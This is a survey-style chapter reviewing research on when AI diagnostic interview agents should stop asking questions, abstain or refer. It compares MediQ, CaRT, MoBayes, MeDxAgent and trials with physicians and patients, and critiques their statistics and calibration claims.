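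## Experiments comparing stopping rules

Researchers have tried several rules for ending interviews in which the agent asks its own questions. These rules are hard to compare because a rule that allows more questions will often give higher accuracy even if it stops at arbitrary moments.

### Comparing rules at the same length

Suppose half of an agent's patients have an obvious illness and half have a puzzling one. These invented figures show how often the agent would be right if it stopped every interview after 4, 8 or 12 questions:

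| | 4 questions | 8 questions | 12 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious illness | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Puzzling illness | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| All patients | 60% | 75% | 85% |

A good stopping rule might end obvious cases after four questions and puzzling ones after 12, averaging eight questions and diagnosing 85% of cases correctly. If stopping every interview at eight questions gave 75% accuracy, the rule would improve accuracy by ten percentage points. Compared with stopping every interview at four, the gain would be 25 points, but 15 of those would come from asking more questions.

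The fair baseline for a stopping rule is a fixed interview length equal to the rule's average. If the rule averages 7.4 questions, the baseline stops a random 60% of interviews after seven questions and the rest after eight. Researchers can also plot accuracy against the average number of questions. The fixed lengths form one curve, and each rule forms another as its threshold changes. The better rule has higher accuracy at the same average length, provided that the question writer, the patient and the diagnosing model stay the same.

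### Confidence checks in MediQ

Li and colleagues made an early comparison of stopping rules in 2024 with MediQ. Its agent has five separate modules, so they could change the confidence check and keep the rest. The later ALFA experiment similarly changed only the question writer.

MediQ's simulated patient works from a list of single facts taken from the case. It answers each question with at most two of these facts, or says that the patient cannot answer. In a test, 89.1% of the statements in its answers agreed with the case file, compared with 62.8% for a model given the whole file and instructed to answer truthfully.

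Before each question, the agent checks whether it is confident enough to answer. Li and colleagues tried three prompts for this:

- **Yes or no:** the model says whether it is confident.
- **Numerical:** it gives a confidence score from 0 to 1.
- **Five-point scale:** it picks a level between "very unconfident" and "very confident", each with a written definition.

With the numerical and five-point prompts, the agent stops asking questions once its confidence passes a threshold. Li and colleagues also tested having the model write a one-sentence reason before its rating, and having it answer the same prompt several times, with the agent using the average or most common reply.

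These are GPT-3.5's results on MediQ's main set of multiple-choice exam cases:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Opening information only, no questions | 45.6% |
| Free to ask or answer, no separate confidence check | 42.2% |
| Best confidence check | 50.2% |
| Full case | 55.8% |

Li and colleagues report that letting models ask questions made them on average 11.3% less accurate than answering at once (3.4 percentage points in the table). Better confidence checks improved accuracy by 22.3% (8.0 points), which left a gap of 10.3% (5.6 points) to accuracy with full information. All three percentages are relative.

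The best check combined the five-point scale, a written reason and three repetitions. Repetition without a reason lowered accuracy. Li and colleagues searched for the best threshold on the main set, which may slightly overstate the gain there, but GPT-3.5 also improved from 45.0% to 59.3% on a second set of 140 skin cases. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, all now more than two years old. Under the basic prompt, each model asked no questions in most cases, so newer models may well have a different baseline.

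Much of the improvement seems to have come from better questions. In the main experiment, the question writer could read the confidence check's output. In one example, the check found that the patient hadn't mentioned any history of liver disease, and the agent then asked about yellowing skin and dark urine. When Li and colleagues hid this output from the question writer, so that the check affected only when the agent stopped, written reasons no longer gave an advantage at a given number of questions. Some confidence checks still did better than others with similar numbers of questions, which suggests that the timing of the stop also mattered.

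### Training a model on pairs of interviews

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, trained a small language model only to decide when to stop. A model trained on ordinary interviews might learn a shortcut, such as stopping whenever the conversation is long. To prevent this, they used pairs of interviews that differ only in the last question and answer:

1. They took simulated interviews and had another model, Llama-3.1-8B, make a diagnosis 50 times after each answer. The share of correct diagnoses is the success rate at that point.
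2. They looked for an answer that raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled the interview up to that point "terminate".
3. They had GPT-4o replace the last question with a different one until the success rate was below 30%. This version got the label "continue".
4. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label, and the small model learned to give a reason before its decision.

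Two hypothetical interviews with the breathless woman could be identical until the last question. In one, that question is about recent operations and reveals her knee surgery, while in the other it is about her appetite. The interviews are equally long, so the model can tell them apart only by what the patient said.

The final training set had about 4,800 examples. Liu and colleagues added earlier parts of the interviews, also labelled "continue", until only 20% of the examples were labelled "terminate". Stopping is also the less common decision in a real interview, since an agent stops only once.

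One model asked 20 questions in every interview and never made a diagnosis. The stopping model read the conversation one answer at a time, and when it decided to stop, Llama diagnosed the patient from the conversation so far. This design is close to ideal because every stopping rule was tested with the same questions and the same diagnosing model, and Liu and colleagues compared each rule with a fixed interview length equal to its average.

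CaRT did better than stopping at a fixed length. The original small model and a version trained on ordinary interviews without the pairs both did about as well as the fixed length. On skin cases, which weren't in the training data, CaRT's lead was smaller, and the other two models did worse than the fixed length. Liu and colleagues show the medical success rates only on graphs, so the exact size of the lead is hard to state.

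Liu and colleagues also trained models to predict the success rate as a confidence score, including one that stopped when its score reached 80%. Confidence scores helped slightly when added to simpler versions of the training, but made no significant difference to the full method. The pairs brought the largest improvement. Without the pairs, the trained model became more likely to stop as the conversation went on, whatever the patient had said, the shortcut Liu and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

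The value of the written reasons is less certain. On 102 test conversations from such pairs, the version without reasons made the right decision 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the full version. Liu and colleagues suggest that the version without reasons had fitted the training data too closely. As evidence, they trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity, and it worked better with the full version (77.4% against 64.5%). But that comparison used only about 30 conversations, and the margins of error overlap.

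"Enough evidence" here means enough for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. A stronger diagnosing model might need fewer answers, so a developer who switched models would probably have to relabel the interviews. Liu and colleagues also removed test interviews in which Llama's success rate never reached 10%. The results therefore don't show what CaRT, which can end an interview only by making a diagnosis, would do when the questions don't yield useful evidence.

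### Ending without a diagnosis

*MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can also abstain (end the interview without a diagnosis). A language model phrases the questions and turns the patient's replies into coded findings. A separate program updates the probability of each disease with Bayes' rule and picks the question with the highest expected information gain.

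The agent must take at least 12 turns before it can stop, because early probabilities depend heavily on the main complaint and on how common each disease is. After that, it stops as soon as one disease's posterior probability reaches the threshold. If no disease has reached it by the maximum number of turns, the agent abstains.

Hedged replies count for less, so they delay stopping. If c is the weight given to a reply, the program replaces the usual likelihood with

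c × P(answer | disease) + (1 − c).

The answer "I think so" has a weight of 0.5. In the earlier example, a clear "yes" to the swollen-leg question was 12 times as likely with an embolism as with a viral infection (0.6 against 0.05). For "I think so", the formula gives 0.8 for an embolism and 0.525 for a viral infection, a ratio of only about 1.5.

Kesmen and colleagues tested the system on 50 DDXPlus patients. This table shows how the threshold affects coverage (the share of patients who get a diagnosis) and the accuracy of those diagnoses. The two language models handle only the conversation.

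| Threshold | GPT-5.4-nano: diagnosed | GPT-5.4-nano: correct among diagnosed | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: diagnosed | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: correct among diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 78% | 100% | 74% |
| 40% | 92% | 83% | 92% | 78% |
| 60% | 86% | 81% | 74% | 81% |
| 80% | 72% | 86% | 64% | 88% |
| 95% | 64% | 88% | 58% | 97% |

With Gemini, the system makes 37 correct diagnoses and 13 wrong ones if it diagnoses everyone. A 95% probability threshold leaves 28 correct diagnoses and one wrong one, so it prevents 12 errors but loses nine correct diagnoses. With GPT-5.4-nano, the same threshold prevents seven errors and loses 11 correct diagnoses. A high threshold is less useful with GPT-5.4-nano because the probabilities are worse at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones, although 50 patients are too few to be sure the models differ.

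Kesmen and colleagues applied the thresholds to the final probabilities of finished interviews, so the results can inform when to withhold a diagnosis. They do not show when to stop asking questions or how many questions a lower threshold would save.

A single score combines accuracy among diagnosed patients (A) and coverage (C) using their harmonic mean, 2 × A × C / (A + C). With Gemini, diagnosing everyone scores 85%, while the 95% threshold scores 73%. Losing a point of coverage lowers the score about as much as losing a point of accuracy, so the score favours low thresholds. That may suit a service that sorts large numbers of patients, but not one where a wrong diagnosis is dangerous.

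GPT-5.4 alone diagnosed 78% of the patients with 64% accuracy. MoBayes, using GPT-5.4-nano and a 70% threshold, diagnosed 80% with 80% accuracy. However, MoBayes took its probabilities from about a million DDXPlus training records, which GPT-5.4 did not have. Kesmen and colleagues also ran a test in which GPT-5.4 supplied both the probabilities and the simulated patients. MoBayes was no longer more accurate in that test. It diagnosed 90% of patients with 78% accuracy, while GPT-5.4 alone diagnosed 86% with 81% accuracy.

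The way patients talk can also change how often an agent abstains. When Kesmen and colleagues made the simulated patients distrustful, giving short answers and withholding information, a language model working alone gave a diagnosis for only 36% of them. MoBayes still gave one for 96%, with 88% accuracy.

### A 95% threshold on 4,421 cases

*MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) tested early stopping on a much larger scale. Its benchmark, MeDxBench, contains 4,421 cases from exams, short case descriptions and journal reports, covering 20 specialties. The simulated patient answers only from the case description and otherwise says "I don't know". The agent, which runs on GPT-4o in the main tests, lists three diagnoses with confidence scores after each answer. It stops when a score reaches 95%, or after 20 turns.

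Sanghvi and colleagues ran one version of the agent with and without early stopping:

| Source | Cases | With early stopping | Always 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD | 200 | 57.0% | 54.5% |
| MedMCQA | 847 | 63.9% | 62.6% |
| MedQA | 1,489 | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| DiagnosisArena | 897 | 22.5% | 24.9% |
| PubMed | 988 | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| All | 4,421 | 51.7% | 51.6% |

Early stopping cut the average interview from 20 turns to about 16 without lowering overall accuracy. Stopping every interview after 16 turns might have done just as well, but Sanghvi and colleagues didn't test this. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent's confidence is well calibrated, though they take it as a sign that it is.

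The effect of the extra turns varied by source, with accuracy rising on the journal reports (DiagnosisArena and PubMed) and falling slightly on the other three. Journal reports are usually longer and may have more left to find after 16 turns. In a second comparison, with an agent that aimed its later questions at its leading diagnoses, the extra turns again raised accuracy on PubMed, by 3.3 points, but lowered it on DiagnosisArena by 2.6 points.

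Adding a panel of specialists shortened the agent's average interview from 16.0 turns to 15.3, and accuracy fell from 52.8% to 51.1%. Nine copies of the model played specialists, such as a cardiologist and a neurologist, and a tenth played a general physician. Another copy then chose among their diagnoses.

Sanghvi and colleagues think that agreement within the panel inflated its confidence. The panel consisted of ten copies of one model reading the same conversation, so their opinions were not independent. This resembles the earlier problem of counting a swollen calf and a painful calf as separate evidence. It is less clear that stopping early caused the drop in accuracy, since a difference of 0.7 turns is small and the panel may have chosen worse diagnoses. Running the panel for 20 turns in every case would help separate these explanations.

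The full MeDxAgent system combines the panel with three components, which summarise the conversation, look up diseases in a medical database, and list the information still missing. The system reached 57.4% accuracy, compared with 47.1% for the basic agent and 66.8% for GPT-4o with the full case. It rarely stopped early, averaging 19.2 turns. Longer interviews alone don't explain its improvement, because a simpler version that always took 20 turns reached only 52.8%.

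An agent can also commit to a few diagnoses too early, even if it continues the interview. When Sanghvi and colleagues told the agent to aim its questions at its three leading diagnoses from the second turn onwards, accuracy fell to 34.7%. When the same instruction applied from the tenth turn, accuracy was 52.8%. Early in the interview, the leading diagnoses often include the wrong diseases, and asking questions to distinguish between them can waste many turns.

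### Deciding, asking or referring

An agent that isn't ready to diagnose can ask the patient another question or hand the case to a doctor. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave models both options rather than combining them into a single option to abstain.

Each model saw 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence about each of 50 DDXPlus patients, which made 200 situations. The models weren't told how much evidence remained. A model that chose to ask saw a list of the hidden items, picked one and received the answer from the patient's record. It then had to diagnose the patient or refer the case.

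Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Gemini gave a diagnosis for 92% of patients once it had 75% of the evidence. Qwen requested more evidence in 80% of cases when it had 25% of the evidence, and in half of cases when it had all of it.

Asking at that last stage isn't necessarily a mistake. Several diseases can remain possible in a DDXPlus case even when the agent has every recorded symptom, and a doctor might reasonably want a scan. Qwen also had no way to detect that the record was exhausted. Still, an agent that does this needs a turn limit or a check for repeated questions, or some of its interviews will continue without result.

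Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen picked useful items. In 105 situations where Qwen asked for an item, they compared the effect of giving it that answer with the effect of giving it the answer to a randomly chosen item. Qwen went on to make a diagnosis in 71 cases after its own choice and in 60 after the random one. The difference was just significant by one test and just missed significance by another (p = 0.052), so Yang and Wu call it inconclusive. There was even less evidence that Qwen's choices made the diagnoses more accurate.

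If the difference is real, an agent's own questions may make it more willing to answer without making it more likely to be right. A confidence threshold would then end the interview even though the diagnosis had become no more reliable. Yang and Wu also compared the three options with a simple choice between diagnosing and abstaining, and neither was clearly better. For Qwen, having three options prevented some wrong diagnoses but also some correct ones.

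### When another question helps

In decision theory, an additional answer can never lower the expected accuracy of an agent that interprets it correctly, because the agent could always ignore it. Real agents sometimes become less accurate when they ask more questions, so they must be obtaining or using the answers poorly.

In 51 of the 261 interviews in CaRT's main test set, a single answer raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. An agent that stopped just before that answer would miss this gain. In the other interviews, the evidence built up more gradually or never became strong, so the exact stopping point probably mattered less.

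Many questions yield no information because the simulated patient can't answer them. On MeDxBench, about 60% of questions got "I don't know", and the share generally rose as the interviews went on. This is partly an artefact of the simulation, since a real patient can usually say whether her leg is swollen even if the case record doesn't mention it. Simulated interviews may therefore make late questions look less useful than they would be in a clinic.

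Sanghvi and colleagues report that versions of their agent with fewer unanswered questions were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.79. This correlation comes almost entirely from one version, which aimed its questions at its leading diagnoses from the second turn. Without that version, the correlation calculated from their published figures falls to about −0.25. Accuracy was also weakly correlated with the total number of turns (0.27).

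MediQ offers the clearest evidence that asking too many questions can lower accuracy, which fell when Li and colleagues set the fixed interview length too high. In a separate analysis of GPT-3.5's interviews under the basic prompt, they removed repeated questions and rewrote the conversation as a paragraph. This raised accuracy by 5.7 points, to 2.3 points above answering without asking any questions. The patient's answers had been useful, but GPT-3.5 had trouble finding them in a cluttered conversation. An agent with this weakness may gain more from a summary of the interview than from a new stopping rule.

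Misunderstood answers can also lead to wrong diagnoses. Kesmen and colleagues examined 83 wrong diagnoses that MoBayes made with six different language models. In 41 of them, the system had recorded at least three symptoms that weren't in the patient's file. If an agent wrongly records a symptom after 5% of its questions, the chance of at least one false symptom after ten questions is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A false symptom that points strongly to the wrong disease can push that disease's probability over the threshold and end the interview.

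### Setting the threshold by the harm of a mistake

The right threshold depends on what happens if the agent is wrong and what else it could do. Suppose it has run out of useful questions and must either diagnose the patient or refer her to a doctor. Let p be the probability of the leading diagnosis, w the harm of a wrong diagnosis and r the cost of a referral. Diagnosing is better when

(1 − p) × w < r,

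which means when p is above 1 − r/w. If a wrong diagnosis is twice as bad as a referral, the threshold is 50%. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 95%, and if it is 100 times as bad, 99%.

The same calculation can help a developer choose a threshold for MoBayes. With Gemini, the 95% threshold prevented 12 wrong diagnoses and led to 21 referrals, counting every abstention as a referral. That threshold is worthwhile if a wrong diagnosis does more than 1.75 times as much harm as a referral. With GPT-5.4-nano, it prevented seven errors and led to 18 referrals, so the ratio would have to be above about 2.6. Many medical errors do more harm than that relative to a referral, which is a reason to prefer a stricter threshold than the harmonic mean suggests.

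A single value of w is too simple when some of the possible diseases are more dangerous than others. Gorry's expected loss accounts for these differences, and an agent could make a diagnosis only when its expected loss is lower than the loss from a referral. Suppose a referral has a loss of 1, missing a pulmonary embolism has a loss of 100, and the patient has a 96% chance of a viral infection and a 4% chance of an embolism. Diagnosing a viral infection then has an expected loss of 0.04 × 100 = 4, so the agent should refer the patient, although a 95% threshold would allow the diagnosis. If the remaining 4% belonged to a mild illness with a loss of only 2 when missed, the expected loss would be 0.08, and the agent should stop and diagnose the viral infection.

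The agent could diagnose a viral infection only once the probability of embolism fell below 1%. Asking about a swollen leg wouldn't be enough, because a "no" would lower that probability only from 4% to about 1.7%. The agent would need more evidence, such as a test result, or it should refer the patient.

MediQ, CaRT, MoBayes and MeDxAgent don't adjust their stopping rules to how dangerous the remaining possible diseases are. Kesmen and colleagues considered setting a separate threshold for each disease but had too few patients to do so. Even MeDxBench would be too small for this, because its 4,421 cases have 4,113 different disease labels. Grouping diseases by how quickly they cause serious harm would provide more cases for setting and testing each threshold.

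## Studies with physicians, patient actors and real users

In most experiments so far, one program questioned another. When people take part, a patient can misunderstand a question, forget an operation or mention something nobody asked about. Researchers can also compare an agent's interviews with a doctor's. Studies with people are expensive, and only a few separate the questioning from the diagnosis.

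### AMIE and patient actors

Tu and colleagues tested AMIE with patient actors, people trained to play a patient from a script. The study used 159 scripts, 20 actors and 20 primary care physicians in Canada and India. For each script, the actor held two text chats of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE and the physician then each ranked three to ten possible diagnoses, and three specialists judged each list.

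AMIE was significantly more accurate than the physicians at every list length from top-1 to top-10. The physicians listed only 5.4 diagnoses on average, which put them at a disadvantage on the longer lists but not in top-1 accuracy.

To find out whether AMIE's lead came from its questions, Tu and colleagues used the shared-reader design, having AMIE make diagnoses from the physicians' chats as well as its own. According to an automated judge, AMIE was about equally accurate with both sets of interviews, and more accurate with either than the physicians had been. Tu and colleagues conclude that AMIE gathered information about as well as the physicians but interpreted it better.

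This is good evidence that the physicians had collected enough information to make better diagnoses than they did, but weaker evidence that AMIE's questions were as good as theirs. With 159 scripts, the test could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points. No physician made diagnoses from AMIE's chats, so the study can't show whether AMIE's histories are equally useful to a human reader. The physicians were also more used to interviewing patients in person, by phone or by video than by typing, and might have learned more that way.

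Tu and colleagues also cut the chats off after different numbers of turns and had AMIE diagnose from each shortened version. Both AMIE and the physicians had gathered enough information for an accurate list of possible diagnoses within the first ten turns, and neither was faster. Many of these interviews could therefore have ended sooner without lowering the diagnostic score, though the later questions may have helped with treatment.

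A doctor can also see the patient again. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes a later AMIE study in which patient actors held three chats about two days apart, with new information at each visit. The study mainly tests treatment decisions, so it adds little evidence about questioning.

### AMIE in a clinic

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a newer version of AMIE with real patients in Boston. A hundred adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a doctor watched by screen sharing and could step in. The study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Before the appointment, each patient's clinician received the chat, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Eight weeks later, three doctors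 who had not seen AMIE's list used the medical records to establish a final diagnosis.

AMIE ranked the final diagnosis first for 55 (56%) of the 98 patients who also attended their appointment, in the top three for 73 (about 75%) and somewhere in its list of up to seven for 88 (90%). For 33 patients, the final diagnosis was on the list but not first. Better questions might have helped AMIE rank some of these diagnoses higher, but it also had no medical records and could not examine anyone.

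These figures may be slightly too high. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. Many of the clinicians had read AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced the diagnosis AMIE was scored against. AMIE tended to be more accurate for these patients, but that may be because their illnesses were easier to diagnose.

Physicians who didn't know whether AMIE or the clinicians had produced each list of diagnoses rated the two sets about equally good. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of questioning either, because the clinicians had the medical record, their own conversation with the patient and usually AMIE's interview too.

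The physicians also rated AMIE's questioning unfavourably on past medical history in two interviews, on family history in four and on medication history in one. In another case, the supervising doctor stepped in to clarify symptoms and rule out an emergency condition. The patient didn't have it, so a diagnostic score would not show that AMIE had left the question open.

AMIE kept a list of diagnoses with probabilities throughout the chat, which let Brodeur and colleagues track its accuracy turn by turn. In interviews that ended successfully, AMIE was already more accurate after the first turn than in unsuccessful ones, and it improved with further turns. It didn't improve during unsuccessful interviews, a pattern that Brodeur and colleagues suggest resembles premature closure in doctors.

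That explanation is doubtful, because the analysis grouped the interviews by their final result. An interview that ends with the right diagnosis will usually show improvement along the way, and one that ends without it usually won't, whatever the reason for the failure. AMIE may have settled on the wrong disease too early, but it may also have asked unhelpful questions or needed a physical examination.

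AMIE's confidence did not predict its accuracy, and its uncertainty fell by a similar amount whether its final list of diagnoses was right or wrong. A rule that ended the interview at a set level of confidence would therefore have been about as likely to stop when the list was wrong as when it was right.

### MIRA and two groups of physicians

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians with MIRA, an agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system. It can question a patient, request a physical examination, order tests and prescribe treatment. The simulated patients came from real emergency admissions for eight diseases, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. Two groups of physicians worked through 311 of the cases with the same options as MIRA. The last two rows show how many of the tests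 in the real patient's record each group ordered.

| | MIRA | Four board-certified physicians | Six physicians of mixed seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
| Requested a physical examination | 97.1% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Recorded blood tests ordered | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| Recorded imaging ordered | 55.3% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

MIRA diagnosed about 30 more patients correctly than the board-certified physicians, but it worked from different evidence. It requested more examinations and nearly twice as many of the recorded blood tests. Part of that difference may come from the software, which listed 246 laboratory tests individually instead of in the usual panels, making them tedious for physicians to select. Ferber and colleagues didn't have MIRA diagnose patients from the physicians' findings, so it is unclear how much of its lead came from questions,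 tests or interpretation.

The simulated patient was checked unusually thoroughly. When 622 questions were rephrased, the content of the answer stayed the same 99.4% of the time, and 99.3% of the original answers agreed with the patient's record. The simulated patient never revealed the diagnosis early, either in 933 interviews or in response to 880 prompts designed to trick it into doing so. In 31 interviews, it mentioned results from before the emergency visit, which a real patient might also know.

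These checks show that the simulated patient is consistent, but not that it is realistic. Its answers come from the history in a discharge summary, which a doctor wrote after interviewing the real patient and usually after learning the diagnosis. By then, the doctor had largely worked out which details mattered.

The supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* analyzes what the simulated patients said in 80 of MIRA's interviews. Depending on the disease, between 22% and 43% of their statements were relevant to the diagnosis. In appendicitis, all the relevant statements had come by the halfway point, while in pulmonary embolism they continued until the end. A short interview may therefore be enough for one disease but not for another. However, there were only ten interviews per disease, and a late statement can be relevant without changing the diagnosis.

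Ferber and colleagues also varied the patients, for example by making them anxious, convinced they were healthy or able to speak only French. MIRA's accuracy fell by 1.2 to 10.0 percentage points. They describe its performance as stable because none of the drops was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the largest drop, from changing the patient's sex, amounts to eight of 80 patients, so the test was too small to rule out a real effect.

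### An emergency simulation with 14,691 student runs

In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) studied the order in which an AI asks questions, runs tests and gives treatments. They connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to BodyInteract, training software in which the user chooses questions, tests and treatments from menus while the patient's condition changes. The AI played each of four cases 60 times. The software company provided data on 14,691 student runs, and an emergency physician played each case once. The student data didn't include individual actions, so the researchers could compare the AI's sequence only with the one physician's.

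These are the combined results for the three emergency-room cases:

| | AI | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the case | 95.0% | 89.3% |
| Average time | 303 seconds | 484 seconds |
| Correct diagnosis | 82.8% | 83.6% |
| Recommended dialogue carried out | 22.2% | 61.9% |

The AI was about as accurate as the students, although it talked to the patient much less. In the pneumonia case, the physician began by talking to the patient. The AI usually started by monitoring vital signs, and asked its first question only after starting treatment, such as oxygen. This may work in an emergency room, where tests can replace much of the history, but an agent that can only ask questions can't order tests.

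The AI's accuracy varied widely between cases. It was right in about 97% of runs on two of the three emergency-room cases, but on the third, pneumonia, it chose the expected diagnosis in only 55% of runs, compared with 94% for the students. It often chose sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from the four options instead. In its written reasoning, it identified pneumonia as the cause of the sepsis, so more questions would probably not have changed its answer.

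The speed comparison somewhat favors the AI, because it could select menu items directly while people had to find and click them. But 79% of the student runs were of the stroke case, which was easier than the others, so the students' averages look better than they would with an even mix of cases.

Meincke and colleagues also had the AI report its probabilities as it worked. The probability of the true diagnosis changed by an average of 14.9 percentage points per step at the start and 6.2 points by the sixth and seventh steps. They take this as a sign that the AI gathered the most valuable information first. But choosing tests in a random order might produce a similar pattern, because probabilities often have less room to change once one diagnosis is much more likely than the others. A comparison with random order would show whether the AI's choice of tests explains the pattern.

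They also describe the AI as well calibrated, partly because it was always right when it gave the true diagnosis a probability of at least 60%. That result is guaranteed, since any diagnosis with a probability above 50% must rank first, so it isn't evidence of calibration. This study therefore doesn't contradict the finding from the Boston clinic that AMIE's confidence didn't predict its accuracy.

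### When the public leads the conversation

AMIE and MIRA lead the interview, but people who ask an ordinary chatbot about their health usually have to decide for themselves what to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,298 people in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read a medical scenario, named conditions that might explain it, and decided what to do, such as stay at home or call an ambulance. Some could use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024, and a control group used whatever source they normally would.

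| | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models given the scenario directly | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o, at some point in its chat with a participant | 65.7% |
| Participants who used a model, in their final answer | Less than 34.5% |

Participants who used a model did no better than the control group. They chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, while the models alone did so 56.3% of the time.

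Much of the first drop in the table seems to come from missing information. In 16 of the 30 chats that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the participant's first message contained only part of what the model needed. One participant with a gallstone scenario mentioned severe stomach pain after a takeaway but not where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion. A good interviewer would have asked where it hurt, so both the participant's description and the model's questioning were at fault.

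GPT-4o often named a relevant condition that the participant then left out of their answer, perhaps because it was one of several suggestions. The second drop therefore has little to do with questioning or diagnosis, and benchmarks that score the agent's own list can't detect it.

The participants were acting out a written scenario and had to remember the symptoms, so they may have left out more than real patients, who can feel where it hurts. The models also weren't instructed to take a history, so the results may not apply to a system like AMIE.

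### What doctors get from the history

The belief that doctors can make most diagnoses from the history comes from small studies of outpatients. In 1975, Hampton and colleagues had doctors write down a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history, and again after the physical examination. The diagnosis after the history matched the final one in 66 of 80 patients (83%). In a similar 1992 study by Peterson and colleagues, which Tu and colleagues cite for their figure of 60–80%, the history led to the final diagnosis in 61 of 80 patients (76%), the examination in ten and laboratory tests in nine.

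AMIE's 56% top-1 accuracy in the Boston clinic is lower, but the patients and methods were too different for a direct comparison. The doctors in the older studies met their patients in person, and those in Hampton's study also had a referral letter in which another doctor had already summarised the problem.

Peterson and colleagues also asked the doctors how confident they were in the correct diagnosis. Their average confidence rose from 7.1 out of 10 after the history to 8.2 after the examination and 9.3 after the tests. More evidence can therefore be useful even when the leading diagnosis stays the same, for instance if a treatment is risky enough that the doctor wants to be almost certain.

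Research on doctors' mistakes suggests that interpretation is often the problem. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine*, examined 100 cases of diagnostic error and found that premature closure was the most common single cause and that lack of knowledge was uncommon. But the reviewers knew that each diagnosis had been wrong, which can make an early decision look more careless than it was. Because the sample included only errors, the study also can't show how often doctors settle on a diagnosis early and are right.

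Graber and colleagues define premature closure as failing to consider reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. This is broader than ending an interview too soon. A doctor can settle on pneumonia after two questions and then ask 15 more about the cough. MeDxAgent had a similar problem when it focused on its leading diagnoses too early. Requiring more questions won't help if they are all about the same disease.

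### Where these studies and the simulations disagree

Tu and colleagues found that AMIE and the physicians differed mainly in how well they interpreted the history. The pattern was similar in EviMed, where GPT-5 made the most correct diagnoses despite finding fewer facts than some weaker models. In Hx2Dx, by contrast, giving every model the same interviews removed about two-thirds of the gap between the best and worst.

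Case difficulty could explain the difference. Hx2Dx uses journal cases in which the agent must also choose the right tests, so a weak interviewer can easily miss the decisive finding. In the AMIE study, ordinary questions produced enough information within ten turns. When almost any competent interview obtains the main facts, most of the remaining difference in accuracy has to come from how those facts are interpreted.

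Studies also conflict on whether an agent's confidence predicts its accuracy. With one of the language models tested, MoBayes was right for 97% of the patients it diagnosed at a 95% confidence threshold, whereas AMIE's confidence in the clinic did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. MoBayes had records of every disease its simulated patients could have, while AMIE relied on a language model's own estimates for patients who could have almost any condition. A threshold that works for a fixed list of diseases may therefore fail in a clinic.

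Simulated patients can also make a system look easier to use than it is. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human result. Results from real patients can be too optimistic as well. The people who talked to AMIE in Boston were volunteers who had a laptop or desktop computer and knew that a doctor was watching. They were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, and the supervising doctors noticed that older patients often needed longer interviews because they typed slowly or had more medicines and past illnesses to describe. A turn budget or time limit based on the volunteers could be too short for older patients.
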